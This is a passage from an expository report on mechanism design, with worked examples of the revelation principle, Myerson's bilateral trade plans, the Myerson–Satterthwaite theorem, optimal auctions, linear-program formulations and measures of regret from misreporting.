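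| True values (seller, buyer) | Plan from the equilibrium with random lies | Plan from the equilibrium where the seller always claims 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 100 | trade with probability 0.64, average price 50 | trade at 90 |
| 0 and 20 | trade with probability 0.4 at 10 | no trade |
| 80 and 100 | trade with probability 0.4 at 90 | trade at 90 |
| 80 and 20 | no trade | no trade |

Both plans are BIC. Here is what each type expects to get from honesty and from lying when the other trader is honest and both traders follow the mediator's recommendation.

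| Type | Random lies: honest | Random lies: lying | Price of 90: honest | Price of 90: lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller, value 0 | 18 | 18 | 45 | 45 |
| Seller, value 80 | 2 | −23.6 | 5 | 5 |
| Buyer, value 100 | 18 | 18 | 10 | 0 |
| Buyer, value 20 | 2 | −23.6 | 0 | −70 |

The tie at 18 is the original indifference between lying and honesty. In the plan with a price of 90, the seller's report has no effect, so the seller has no reason to lie. No type expects to lose by taking part in either plan.

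The fixed price is also DSIC. The plan with random lies, like Myerson's 5/6 plan, needs confidential reports. If a weak seller learned that the buyer was weak, the seller would expect $0.64\times 50=32$ from reporting honestly and $0.4\times 90=36$ from claiming 80.

A mediator who assumes reports under the split-the-difference plan are truthful would expect a surplus of 35, but the plan yields 20 or 30, depending on the equilibrium. The best BIC plan, computed in the next section, yields 33.33. By the revelation principle, no equilibrium of any other plan does better, including plans with counter-offers, deadlines or several rounds of bargaining.

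### Honesty and obedience

In many problems people also choose actions that nobody else can control or observe, such as how hard to work. Myerson extended the principle to these problems in a 1982 paper. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, describe his version as the principle's most general form for one-shot games. In it, the mediator collects reports and privately recommends an action to each participant. Participants must be willing to report truthfully and to follow the recommendations, requirements that Myerson called "truthtelling" and "obedience", according to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare.

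The same idea works when participants also choose actions after the mechanism replies, though the construction has more steps. From the reported types, the mediator computes the message each participant would have sent in the old equilibrium, the reply each would have received, and the action each would then have taken. The mediator recommends that action. Participants see only their recommendations, which are never more informative than what they would have seen in the old mechanism. Any way of misreporting a type and then disobeying the recommendation was therefore also available in the old mechanism, where the equilibrium condition ensures that no one gains from it.

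The constraints have to cover combinations of lying and disobeying. Gan, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Coordination in Generalized Principal-Agent Problems*, write them out for a principal and a single agent. After a report of $t$, the principal plays $x$ and recommends action $a$ with probability $\pi(x,a\mid t)$. The agent sees $x$ before acting and gets a payoff $V(x,a;t)$. In this report's notation, honesty and obedience are optimal if

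$$\sum_{x,a}\pi(x,a\mid t)\,V(x,a;t)\;\ge\;\sum_{x,a}\pi(x,a\mid r)\,\max_{a'}V(x,a';t)\qquad\text{for all } t \text{ and } r.$$

On the right-hand side, an agent of type $t$ reports $r$ and then picks the action $a'$ that best suits their true type, regardless of the recommendation. The case $r=t$ covers agents who report honestly and then disobey.

The traders' right to refuse a trade is an action of this kind. In the plan with random lies, a strong seller who claims 0 and must accept every recommendation expects to lose 23.6. A seller who can refuse could reject prices of 10 and 50 and sell only at 90. That price comes up only if the buyer is weak and the mediator keeps the buyer's report but replaces the seller's, which has probability $0.5\times 0.4\times 0.6=0.12$. Lying and then refusing bad prices therefore earns an expected 1.2, which is much better than losing 23.6 but still less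 than the 2 from honesty.

Myerson's Nobel lecture includes an example with a hidden action and no private information. A project costs 100 and returns 240 if it succeeds, which happens with probability 1/2 if the manager is diligent and 1/4 otherwise. A manager who neglects it gets private benefits worth 30. The manager has no wealth and gets a wage $w$ after a success and nothing after a failure. Obedience then requires $w/2\ge w/4+30$, so $w$ must be at least 120. At that wage, the manager expects 60. A well-run project earns only 20 on average before paying the manager, so the investors lose 40 on average. The revelation principle lets Myerson conclude that no contract would let them profit unless the manager put up at least 40 of their own money.

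If nobody has private information, incentive compatibility requires only obedience, and the incentive-compatible plans are what Robert Aumann called correlated equilibria in 1974. Myerson's *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility* gives an example with two players. The first chooses between $x_1$ and $y_1$, the second between $x_2$ and $y_2$, and the table lists the first player's payoff before the second's.

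| | $x_2$ | $y_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| $y_1$ | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |

A mediator picks one of the three cells other than $(x_1,y_2)$ at random and tells each player only their own part. If the first player hears $y_1$, the second is equally likely to have heard $x_2$ or $y_2$, so both actions earn 2.5 and the first player has no reason to disobey. If the first player hears $x_1$, the second must have heard $x_2$, and obeying earns 5 instead of 4. The second player's position is symmetric. Each player's expected payoff is 3.33, compared with 2.5 in the equilibrium where they randomise independently. The advice has to be private, because if the mediator announced $(y_1,x_2)$ to both, the first player would switch to $x_1$ and get 5.

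### The approximate version

People who only roughly optimise do not play an exact equilibrium. Suppose that the strategies $s_i$ merely come close, so that no type can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by sending a different message:

$$W_i(s_i(t_i);t_i)\;\ge\;W_i(m_i;t_i)-\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every } i,\ t_i \text{ and } m_i.$$

The operator can build the same proxies as before. A type $t_i$ that reports $r_i$ still earns $W_i(s_i(r_i);t_i)$, which is now at most $\varepsilon$ more than it would earn by reporting honestly. The direct mechanism is therefore *ε-BIC*, meaning that no type can raise its interim expected payoff by more than $\varepsilon$ by misreporting when the others are honest. *Welfare-Preserving $\varepsilon$-BIC to BIC Transformation with Negligible Revenue Loss* (2020) uses this condition for any number of participants. The $\varepsilon$ in the direct mechanism is no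 larger than the $\varepsilon$ in the original, however many participants, types or messages there are. It can be smaller, because a participant can now deviate only to messages that some type sends.

Suppose that weak traders in the split-the-difference plan lie with probability $\lambda$ instead of 0.6. A weak trader then faces an admission of weakness with probability $(1-\lambda)/2$. If $\lambda$ is below 0.6, always lying is the best response, and it improves on the mixture by

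$$(1-\lambda)(15-25\lambda).$$

At $\lambda=0$, the formula gives the gain of 15 from the previous section. At $\lambda=0.5$, it gives 1.25. The direct mechanism that simulates the behaviour at $\lambda=0.5$ trades with probability 0.75 when both traders are weak and 0.5 when only one is. An honest weak seller expects 21.25, and one who claims 80 expects 22.50, so the mechanism is 1.25-BIC. Its surplus is 23.75, compared with 20 in the exact equilibrium with random lies, because the traders lie less than is in their interest.

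Balseiro, Besbes and Castro (2021), in *Mechanism Design under Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, rely on the approximate version to study a seller with one buyer who settles for any response within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The seller could use any set of messages. By the approximate principle, it is enough to choose a chance of sale $x(v)$ and a payment $p(v)$ for each value $v$, subject to

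$$v\,x(v)-p(v)\ge 0,\qquad v\,x(v)-p(v)\;\ge\;v\,x(v')-p(v')-\varepsilon .$$

Balseiro and colleagues assume that a buyer with several acceptable responses picks the one the seller prefers. Economists often assume this for exact equilibria too, where it only breaks ties. The assumption is stronger when $\varepsilon>0$, because the buyer may then accept a loss of up to $\varepsilon$ to benefit the seller.

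Some of the convenient structure of exact BIC disappears. Adding the inequality for $v$ to the one for $v'$ gives

$$(v-v')\,(x(v)-x(v'))\;\ge\;-2\varepsilon,$$

so the chance of sale can fall as the value rises, as long as it does not fall by much. The allocation rule no longer determines the payments either. Balseiro and colleagues have to keep track of the buyer's best misreport as well, which under exact incentive compatibility is simply the truth.

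### From all institutions to a list of inequalities

With the revelation principle, a designer looking for the best mechanism only has to choose an allocation and a list of payments for each combination of types. Otherwise, the designer would have to compare every possible set of messages, number of rounds and rule for turning messages into outcomes, and find the equilibria of each resulting mechanism.

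For the seller and the buyer, this means eight numbers. Let $q_{j,k}$ be the probability of trade when the seller reports $j$ and the buyer reports $k$, and let $y_{j,k}$ be the price if they trade. Each $q_{j,k}$ lies between 0 and 1. There are four participation constraints, one for each type of each trader, and four honesty constraints, because each type has one possible lie. The honesty constraints contain products such as $q_{0,20}\,y_{0,20}$, which are awkward to optimise over. Myerson removes them by treating the expected payment $p_{j,k}=q_{j,k}\,y_{j,k}$ as the variable in place of the price. The weak seller's honesty constraint becomes

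$$\tfrac12 p_{0,20}+\tfrac12 p_{0,100}\;\ge\;\tfrac12 p_{80,20}+\tfrac12 p_{80,100},$$

and the weak buyer's becomes

$$\tfrac12(100q_{0,100}-p_{0,100})+\tfrac12(100q_{80,100}-p_{80,100})\;\ge\;\tfrac12(100q_{0,20}-p_{0,20})+\tfrac12(100q_{80,20}-p_{80,20}).$$

Every term is a variable multiplied by a known number, because the prior and the values are fixed in advance. The expected surplus is also linear in the variables:

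$$\tfrac14\left(100q_{0,100}+20q_{0,20}+20q_{80,100}-60q_{80,20}\right).$$

Maximising a linear expression under linear constraints is a *linear program*, which standard software solves quickly at this size. The problem remains linear with hidden actions because the best disobedient payoff in the inequality from Gan and colleagues, $\max_{a'}V(x,a';t)$, is a constant that the designer can compute beforehand, which leaves the constraint linear in the probabilities $\pi$. The approximate version also remains linear, since it only subtracts $\varepsilon$ from one side of each honesty constraint.

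The reduction also implies that if no BIC direct mechanism achieves a goal, then no equilibrium of any mechanism does. An impossibility proof for truthful direct mechanisms therefore also applies to auctions, negotiations and votes.

A researcher can find the best direct mechanism and then "translate back" to a more realistic one, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains. In badger's example, two housemates are deciding whether to paint a room for $300, and each one's value for the result is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $300. Under the best BIC plan that covers the bill and leaves neither worse off, they paint the room if their values add up to more than $375. Each housemate pays $150, and the one with the higher value also gives the other a third of the difference between their values.

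Few people would propose these rules, but the same outcomes arise if each housemate writes down a bid, they paint the room if the bids add up to more than 300, and they split any excess equally. In equilibrium, a housemate with value $v$ bids $25+\tfrac23 v$. Two such bids exceed 300 exactly when the values exceed 375, and half the difference between the bids is a third of the difference between the values. The bids are not honest, since someone who values the room at 240 bids 185, but they lead to the same outcome as the honest plan.

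## Computing the best result a truthful mechanism can reach

The split-the-difference plan would yield a surplus of 35 if the traders were honest. That is the *first best*, the highest surplus any plan could produce if the mediator knew both values. Because the mediator doesn't know them, every plan may fall short of the first best. The *second best* is the highest surplus among plans that are BIC and satisfy the *participation constraints*, which require that no type expects to lose by taking part. By the revelation principle, no mechanism that people are free to stay out of has an equilibrium with a higher surplus.

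The second best is therefore the right comparison for a nearly truthful mechanism. Suppose a trading plan yields a surplus of $33. It falls $2 short of the first best, but the second best is $33.33, so no redesign could recover more than a third of a dollar unless it relied on traders who pass up a gain from lying.

### The best plan for the seller and the buyer

Myerson starts with plans that treat the two traders alike. Two weak traders always trade at 50, and two strong traders never trade. If exactly one trader is weak, they trade with probability $q$ at a price that gives the weak trader a profit of $y$, so the price is $y$ when the seller is weak and $100-y$ when the buyer is. Split-the-difference is the case $q=1$, $y=10$.

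A strong trader earns $20-y$ from a trade, so participation requires $y\le 20$. A weak seller who claims to be strong gives up the sale to a strong buyer but may sell to a weak buyer at $100-y$ instead of 50. For honesty to be at least as good,

$$\tfrac12\,qy+\tfrac12\cdot 50\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,q(100-y),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q\le\frac{25}{50-y}.$$

The limit on $q$ rises with $y$, because a weak trader who earns more from admitting weakness has less reason to hide it. At $y=10$ the limit is 5/8, so split-the-difference, which has $q=1$, far exceeds it. The best choice is the largest permitted profit, $y=20$, which allows $q=5/6$. This is the BIC plan from the earlier comparison with DSIC. Its surplus is $(100+20q+20q)/4=25+10q=33.33$. This is 1.67 less than the surplus at $q=1$, because there is a 1/12 chance that the mediator blocks a trade worth 20.

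An asymmetric plan cannot beat this, as a short calculation with the eight-variable program from the previous section shows. Multiply the constraints by 2 to clear the halves. Then add the two honesty constraints of the weak traders to twice the participation constraints of the strong traders. Every payment cancels, which leaves

$$100\,q_{0,100}-60\,q_{0,20}-60\,q_{80,100}-220\,q_{80,20}\;\ge\;0.$$

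Since $q_{0,100}$ is at most 1, $q_{0,20}+q_{80,100}$ is at most 5/3, and the surplus is at most $(100+20\cdot\tfrac53)/4=33.33$.

Each coefficient is the amount a trade adds to the mediator's budget, or takes from it if negative. A trade between a weak seller and a strong buyer creates 20. But a weak buyer who posed as strong would value the same trade 80 more than the strong buyer does, and the mediator has to leave the weak buyer that much to keep them honest, so the coefficient is $20-80=-60$. The coefficient for a strong seller and a weak buyer is also $-60$, by symmetry. Trades between two weak traders bring in 100 and pay for the others. The first best has all three kinds of worthwhile trade at full probability, for a total of $100-60-60=-20$, or $-5$ after multiplying by the probability 1/4 of each case. A mediator could therefore reach a surplus of 35 only by putting in 5 dollars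 of outside money on average, which would raise the surplus by 1.67 over the best possible without outside money.

### Efficiency when people can lie

When the 5/6 plan blocks a trade between a weak seller and a strong buyer, both would be better off trading. The plan is therefore inefficient by the classical standard, which looks only at who ends up with the object. Holmstrom and Myerson instead evaluate the rules, comparing them only with other rules that satisfy the incentive constraints. A plan is *ex ante incentive efficient* if no incentive-compatible plan gives both traders a higher expected payoff before they learn their types. The 5/6 plan meets this condition and gives each trader an expected payoff of 16.67.

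Strong traders get nothing from it, though. Lowering $y$ gives them something, at the cost of fewer trades.

| Plan | Strong type expects | Weak type expects | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y=20$, $q=5/6$ | 0 | 33.33 | 33.33 |
| $y=10$, $q=5/8$ | 3.13 | 28.13 | 31.25 |
| $y=0$, $q=1/2$ | 5 | 25 | 30 |

All three plans are *interim incentive efficient*, meaning that no incentive-compatible plan is better for every type of both traders. According to Myerson, a generalised version of John Nash's bargaining theory selects the last one. So 33.33 is the benchmark only for total surplus, and a designer who cares more about strong traders has to maximise a different objective under the same constraints. Some plans are not optimal however the designer weights the types. For example, strong types expect 2 and weak types 18 in the equilibrium of split-the-difference with random lies, and the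 plan in the middle row gives every type more.

The gap between first and second best also depends on who owns the object at the start. Suppose the owner is the person who values it at 20 or 100, and the potential buyer values it at 0 or 80. Trade is worthwhile only if the owner's value is 20 and the buyer's is 80, and both accept a price of 50 in exactly that case. The first best is now feasible, and the only mediator needed is someone to propose the price. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that, without transaction costs, free trade leads to an efficient allocation regardless of who owns what at the start. Myerson treats incentive constraints as one source of those costs.

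### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that a gap normally exists when values vary continuously. They assume that the seller's value $s$ and the buyer's value $b$ are independent, that each has a positive density throughout some interval, and that the two intervals overlap. Both traders are risk-neutral and may refuse to take part once they know their own value, and no outsider supplies money. Under these conditions, every BIC mechanism sometimes fails to transfer the object when $b>s$ or sometimes transfers it when $b<s$.

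One proof, which Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, develop from work by several earlier authors, starts with a Groves mechanism. Whenever $b>s$, the buyer pays $s$ and the seller receives $b$. Each trader then earns the full gain $b-s$, and honesty is a dominant strategy. But the gain arises only once and two people receive it, so an outsider has to supply an amount equal to the expected gains from trade. Let $F_S(t)$ be the probability that the seller's value is at most $t$, and $F_B(t)$ the same for the buyer. The expected gains are

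$$\int F_S(t)\,\big(1-F_B(t)\big)\,dt,$$

because the integrand is the chance that both traders would accept a price of $t$.

The outsider can recover some of this through entry fees. The fee for each trader can be at most what their worst-off type expects to gain, since that type would otherwise stay away. For the buyer, this is the type with the lowest value, $\underline b$, and the fee covers exactly the part of the integral below $\underline b$. For the seller, it is the type with the highest value, $\bar s$, and the fee covers the part above $\bar s$. The part between them remains:

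$$\int_{\underline b}^{\bar s}F_S(t)\,\big(1-F_B(t)\big)\,dt\;>\;0.$$

Different payments cannot avoid this shortfall. By the payment formula, any BIC mechanism with the same trades gives each type the same interim payoff, up to a constant for each trader. The fees already set these constants as favourably as possible, so the remaining integral is the smallest subsidy that makes the first best feasible.

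If both values are uniform between 0 and 1, the worst-off types are a buyer with value 0 and a seller with value 1. Neither expects any gain from trade, so the mechanism cannot collect fees, and the subsidy must equal the entire expected gains from trade, 1/6.

Without a subsidy, the mechanism has to give up some trades. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that a trading rule in which higher-value buyers trade at least as often, and higher-value sellers at most as often, is feasible if and only if

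$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\beta(b)-\sigma(s))\,x(s,b)\big]\ge 0,\qquad \beta(b)=b-\frac{1-F_B(b)}{f_B(b)},\quad \sigma(s)=s+\frac{F_S(s)}{f_S(s)},$$

where $x(s,b)$ is the chance of trade and $f_S$ and $f_B$ are the densities. This is the continuous version of the budget in the trading example: the two fractions measure what the mechanism must leave to other types to keep them honest. In the uniform case $\beta(b)-\sigma(s)$ is $2(b-s)-1$, so the average gap between the two values, among pairs that trade, must be at least 1/2. Under the first best it would be only 1/3. The cheapest way to raise the average is to drop the trades with the smallest gaps. If the traders trade only when $b-s\ge d$, the average gap is $(1+2d)/3$, which reaches 1/2 at $d=1/4$. The second best therefore trades whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Its expected surplus is 9/64, or 84% of the first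 best.

A game studied by Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson reaches this maximum. Each trader names a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In one equilibrium neither names their true value. The seller asks for $\tfrac23 s+\tfrac14$ and the buyer offers $\tfrac23 b+\tfrac1{12}$, so they trade exactly when $b-s\ge\tfrac14$. With the two-value traders, however, the game's equilibria yield only 20 or 30 out of a possible 33.33.

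Reaching the second best also requires traders to commit to the mechanism's outcome. Ausubel and colleagues point out that, with probability 7/32, the two offers reveal a gain from trade but the rules forbid the trade. Traders who expect to reopen talks after such a failure will bid differently from the start. The theorem's limits also apply to any sequence of offers and counteroffers if both sides discount the future at the same rate, with delay taking the place of a lower chance of trade.

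Efficient trade may still be possible when the theorem's assumptions fail, either because types are correlated or because each trader has only a few possible values. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, all equally likely. A fixed price of 2 achieves the first best, because both accept it when the values are 1 and 3, the only case in which trade is worthwhile. Adding even a small positive density across the intervals from 1 to 4 and from 0 to 3 makes the first best infeasible again. The theorem therefore doesn't cover Myerson's two-value traders, so their gap had to be calculated directly.

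Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that for independent values the second best is always at least half of the first best, and that some priors bring it arbitrarily close to half. Earlier results had placed the worst-case ratio between 0.317 and 0.736. A trading mechanism that achieves 55% of the first best may thus be close to optimal for one prior and poor for another, and telling which requires computing the second best for the actual prior.

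### The most a seller can earn

Revenue needs a benchmark of its own. Myerson derived it for a seller with one object and several bidders with independent values. Averaging the payment formula over a bidder's possible values gives their expected payment as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi(t)\,Q(t)\big]-U(a),\qquad \varphi(t)=t-\frac{1-F(t)}{f(t)},$$

where $Q(t)$ is the interim chance of winning, $U(a)$ is the payoff of the lowest type, and $F$ and $f$ are the distribution and density of the bidder's value. Economists call $\varphi(t)$ the *virtual value*. Selling slightly more often to type $t$ brings in up to $t$ each time, but every higher type could then pose as $t$, so the seller has to charge all of them a little less. The fraction is the ratio of those higher types to the types at $t$. The function $\beta$ in the trading condition has exactly this form.

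The seller's expected revenue is the expected virtual value of the winner minus the expected surplus of the lowest types. The best rule therefore gives the object to the bidder with the highest virtual value, provided it exceeds the object's worth to the seller, and gives the lowest types no surplus. This rule is BIC if the virtual value $\varphi$ rises with the bidder's value. If $\varphi$ falls somewhere, the rule would make some types win less often than lower types, which violates BIC. Myerson's ironing procedure fixes this by averaging the virtual value over a range containing the decrease, so that all types in that range get the same priority.

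For values uniform between 0 and 1, $\varphi(v)=2v-1$, which is negative when $v$ is below 1/2. If the object is worth nothing to the seller, the best auction is a second-price auction with a reserve (minimum) price of 1/2, however many bidders there are. The University of Edinburgh's *AGTA Tutorial 8 Solutions* (2026) work out the revenue for two bidders. Without a reserve, the winner pays the lower of the two values, which is 1/3 on average. With a reserve of 1/2, the outcomes are as follows.

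| Values | Probability | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1/2 | 1/4 | no sale |
| One above 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both above 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 |

The expected revenue is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac5{12}$, or about 0.417. A seller who knew both values could charge the higher one and earn 2/3 on average. An auction with revenue of 0.41 therefore earns 62% of this first best and 98% of the second best, 5/12.

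The optimal auction gives up a quarter of all sales, and when bidders are unequal it may also sell to a lower bidder. In another Edinburgh exercise, one bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the other's between 0 and 1.5. If they report 0.7 and 0.8, their virtual values are 0.4 and 0.1, so the lower bid wins. Handicapping the bidder who probably has the higher value discourages that bidder from bidding low.

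Myerson notes that bidders in this auction still report truthfully when the seller's prior is wrong, because the winner pays the lowest report that would still have won, as in a second-price auction. A seller who wrongly set the reserve at 0.6 in the uniform example would earn 0.405 instead of 0.417. Finding more bidders can matter more than finding the best reserve, since a second-price auction with three uniform bidders and no reserve earns 1/2, more than the best possible auction with two.

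### The linear program and its size

Nobody has found a comparable formula for selling several different items to several bidders, outside special cases. If the number of types is finite, though, the best mechanism is the solution of a linear program. Suppose there are $n$ bidders and $m$ items, bidder $i$ values item $j$ at $t_{ij}$, the value of a bundle is the sum of its items' values, and bidders' types are independent. Let $x_{ij}(t)$ be the chance that bidder $i$ gets item $j$. The program is

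$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_t f(t)\sum_i p_i(t)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{t_{-i}}f(t_{-i})\Big[\sum_j t_{ij}\,x_{ij}(t)-p_i(t)\Big]\ge \sum_{t_{-i}}f(t_{-i})\Big[\sum_j t_{ij}\,x_{ij}(r_i,t_{-i})-p_i(r_i,t_{-i})\Big],\\
& \sum_{t_{-i}}f(t_{-i})\Big[\sum_j t_{ij}\,x_{ij}(t)-p_i(t)\Big]\ge 0,\\
& \sum_i x_{ij}(t)\le 1,\qquad x_{ij}(t)\ge 0,
\end{aligned}$$

where $f$ now stands for probabilities. The honesty constraint applies to every bidder $i$, true type $t_i$ and false report $r_i$, and the supply constraint to every item and every list of types $t$. To maximise surplus instead, replace the payments in the objective with the bidders' values for what they get.

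If each item can have $k$ values, a bidder has $k^m$ types and there are $k^{nm}$ lists of types, each with $n(m+1)$ variables. BIC needs $nk^{2m}$ honesty and participation constraints. DSIC needs $nk^{m(n+1)}$, because its constraints apply separately to every list of the others' reports. An appendix to *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2017) lists the number of variables and of DSIC constraints for two bidders and three items. The table adds the smaller BIC count.

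| Values per item | Variables | BIC constraints | DSIC constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 125,000 | 31,250 | 3.9 million |
| 6 | 373,000 | 93,312 | 20 million |
| 7 | 941,000 | 235,298 | 81 million |

Five values per item describe only coarsely what a bidder might pay, and adding a third bidder would multiply the number of type lists by 125.

Under BIC, the program can avoid the growth caused by adding bidders. A bidder's incentives depend only on their interim chances of winning and interim payment, so the program can use those as its variables, 1,000 of them in the first row. It then needs extra constraints to keep the bidders' chances compatible with a single copy of each item. Liu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values*, note that the best BIC auction can then be found in time polynomial in the total number of types. But the number of types grows exponentially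 with the number of items. Ten items with five values each give a bidder 9.8 million types.

Symmetry doesn't make the general case easy either. Liu, Liu and Wang studied DSIC auctions in which every bidder's value for every item comes from the same distribution. If that distribution has only two values, they can write down the optimal auction. If the number of values is unrestricted, computing the optimal revenue is *#P-hard*, meaning at least as hard as counting, for example, how many subsets of a list of numbers add up to a given total. This holds even for a single buyer, for whom BIC and DSIC coincide. In their hard cases, the best mechanism offers all the items together at one of two known prices, and choosing between them requires counting the value combinations that reach the higher price.

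Designers therefore fall back on the coarse grids, approximate algorithms and learned mechanisms described at the start. Conitzer, Feng and colleagues (2020) point out in *Welfare-Preserving ε-BIC to BIC Transformation with Negligible Revenue Loss* that the resulting mechanisms are often only approximately truthful. These methods also leave designers without the exact benchmark for judging the result.

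An upper bound can stand in for the exact optimum. In the trading example, adding the constraints with weights 1, 1, 2 and 2 made the payments cancel and proved that no plan yields more than 33.33. Any other nonnegative weights that cancel the payments also give a valid upper bound, though perhaps a looser one. Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026), in *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*, train a neural network to find good weights for DSIC auctions, and the network's structure guarantees that the payments cancel. They tested it on two bidders and two items, with all values uniform between 0 and 1. The exact linear program was already intractable with 12 values per item. With 10 values it gave a revenue of 1.021, which is too high because their grid rounds every value up. The network's weights, on a grid of 50 values and with a correction for the rounding, proved that no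 DSIC auction earns more than 0.892. The best known DSIC auction earns 0.876, so it is at most 1.8% below the optimum.

RegretNet, a learned auction that is only nearly truthful, earns 0.908 on honest reports, above the upper bound of 0.892 for DSIC auctions. It may not exceed the BIC second best, though, because with several items a BIC auction can earn strictly more than any DSIC auction.

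## Choosing a measure of the gain from misreporting

RegretNet's revenue of 0.908 is calculated on the assumption that bidders are honest, although its training leaves them something to gain from lying. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on how much they could gain. Researchers measure this gain in several ways, and the results can differ widely. For Myerson's 5/6 plan, which allocates an object worth at most 100, one standard measure is zero and another is 16.67.

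Economists measure such gains because they expect people to pass up small ones. Carroll (2012), in *Approaches to mechanism design with boundedly rational agents*, defines a mechanism's *susceptibility* as the most expected utility any participant can ever gain by misreporting, and assumes that people are truthful if this amount is small enough. Lubin and Parkes (2012), in *Approximate Strategyproofness*, compare the gain with the disutility $C$ of manipulation, from sources such as the effort of predicting the others' reports, the time it takes to compute the best lie, or a dislike of lying. If the gain is at most $C$, lying leaves the participant no better off.

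Their survey also explains why a designer would settle for this. Exact strategyproofness rules out many desirable goals, including efficient trade without outside money, and few mechanisms in use are exactly strategyproof. US Treasury debt auctions, for example, are not.

### What participants know and whose gain counts

Let $g_i(r_i;t)$ be participant $i$'s gain from reporting $r_i$ instead of the truth when the types are $t$ and the others are honest:

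$$g_i(r_i;t)=\big[v_i(x(r_i,t_{-i}),t_i)-p_i(r_i,t_{-i})\big]-\big[v_i(x(t),t_i)-p_i(t)\big].$$

Participants who know only their own type have to choose one lie and use it whatever the others' types turn out to be. The most they can gain on average is their *interim regret*, $G_i(t_i)$. Participants who know everyone's type can fit the lie to the case, and the most they can gain is their *ex post regret*, $R_i(t)$:

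$$G_i(t_i)=\max_{r_i}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g_i(r_i;t)\,\big|\,t_i\big],\qquad R_i(t)=\max_{r_i}\,g_i(r_i;t).$$

Neither kind of regret can be negative, since the truthful report $r_i=t_i$ gives a gain of zero. With a continuum of types there may be no best lie, and the maximum then means the supremum. Taking the worst case or the average of each kind of regret gives four measures.

| Measure | Condition, for every participant $i$ |
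|---|---|
| ε-BIC | $G_i(t_i)\le\varepsilon$ for every type $t_i$ |
| Expected interim regret | $\mathbb{E}[G_i(t_i)]\le\varepsilon$ |
| Expected ex post regret | $\mathbb{E}[R_i(t)]\le\varepsilon$ |
| Worst ex post regret (ε-DSIC) | $R_i(t)\le\varepsilon$ for every list of types $t$ |

A bound on the worst case also bounds the average, so ε-DSIC implies the other three conditions, and ε-BIC implies that expected interim regret is at most $\varepsilon$. Conitzer and colleagues prove that expected ex post regret is never smaller than expected interim regret. An agent who knows the others' types can still tell the lie that is best on average, so knowing more cannot reduce the expected gain.

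Neither ε-BIC nor a bound on expected ex post regret implies the other. ε-BIC limits every type's gain, but only from misreports chosen without knowing the others' types. Expected ex post regret covers misreports chosen with that knowledge, but it averages over types, so it can be small even when one type gains a lot. Lubin and Parkes also define the worst type's expected ex post regret, $\max_{t_i}\mathbb{E}[R_i(t)\mid t_i]$, which is at least as large as both of the other measures.

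### The measures on one auction

Suppose two bidders have independent values, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Both report a value, and the higher bidder wins and pays the amount they reported. A truthful bidder earns nothing, so the gain from misreporting is whatever a bidder earns by doing it.

A bidder with value $v$ who reports $r$ against an honest rival wins with probability $r$ and has expected payoff $r(v-r)$. The best misreport is $r=v/2$, which gains $v^2/4$ over reporting truthfully. The worst-case gain is 1/4, at $v=1$, and the average gain over all types is 1/12.

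Now suppose the bidder knows that the rival's value is $w$. If $w$ is below $v$, the bidder can win the object by reporting just above $w$, for a gain of almost $v-w$. If $w$ is above $v$, no misreport helps. A bidder with value $v$ therefore gains $v^2/2$ on average over $w$, twice what the uninformed bidder gains. Averaged over both values, the gain is 1/6. The worst case is a bidder with value 1 facing a rival with value 0, who can get the object for almost nothing and gain almost 1.

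Under the split-the-difference trading plan, a weak seller who knows that the buyer is weak can sell at 90 instead of 50, so their ex post regret is 40. Under the 5/6 plan, it is the 16.67 found earlier. In both plans, the seller's ex post regret is zero in the other three cases. The buyer's figures are the same by symmetry.

| | Pay-your-report auction | Split-the-difference | 5/6 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
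| Worst type's interim regret (ε-BIC) | 1/4 | 15 | 0 |
| Expected interim regret | 1/12 | 7.50 | 0 |
| Expected ex post regret | 1/6 | 10 | 4.17 |
| Worst type's expected ex post regret | 1/2 | 20 | 8.33 |
| Worst ex post regret (ε-DSIC) | 1 | 40 | 16.67 |

Expected ex post regret is smaller than worst interim regret in the auction but larger in the 5/6 plan, so neither measure bounds the other.

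Lubin and Parkes call the ex post view extreme because it treats participants as perfectly informed about the others' reports. They still see reasons to use it. It departs least from strategyproofness, it bounds interim regret from above, and participants who later learn what they could have gained may consider the mechanism unfair. A winner in the pay-your-report auction who finds out that the rival bid 0.2 will probably feel this way.

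Interim measures have a different weakness because they depend on the prior. Lubin and Parkes describe a prior-free version that takes the worst case over all distributions from which the others' types could be drawn independently. For the pay-your-report auction this gives 1 instead of 1/4, because the distribution could put almost all its probability on rival values near 0. Schummer (1999), in *Almost-dominant Strategy Implementation*, objects that under a Bayesian measure a rule can count as nearly impossible to manipulate even though misreporting offers a small chance of a very large gain. Relying on such a measure is safe only if participants know no more than the planner thinks they do.

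Lubin and Parkes think percentiles may be a useful compromise. In the pay-your-report auction, a bidder's ex post regret exceeds $x$ with probability $(1-x)^2/2$. The regret is zero half the time, above 0.29 a quarter of the time and above 0.68 one time in twenty. Counting the cases in which someone could gain is cruder. By that count the two trading plans are equally bad, since a seller can gain in one case out of four under both. But the gain is 40 under one plan and 16.67 under the other.

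### What an average can hide

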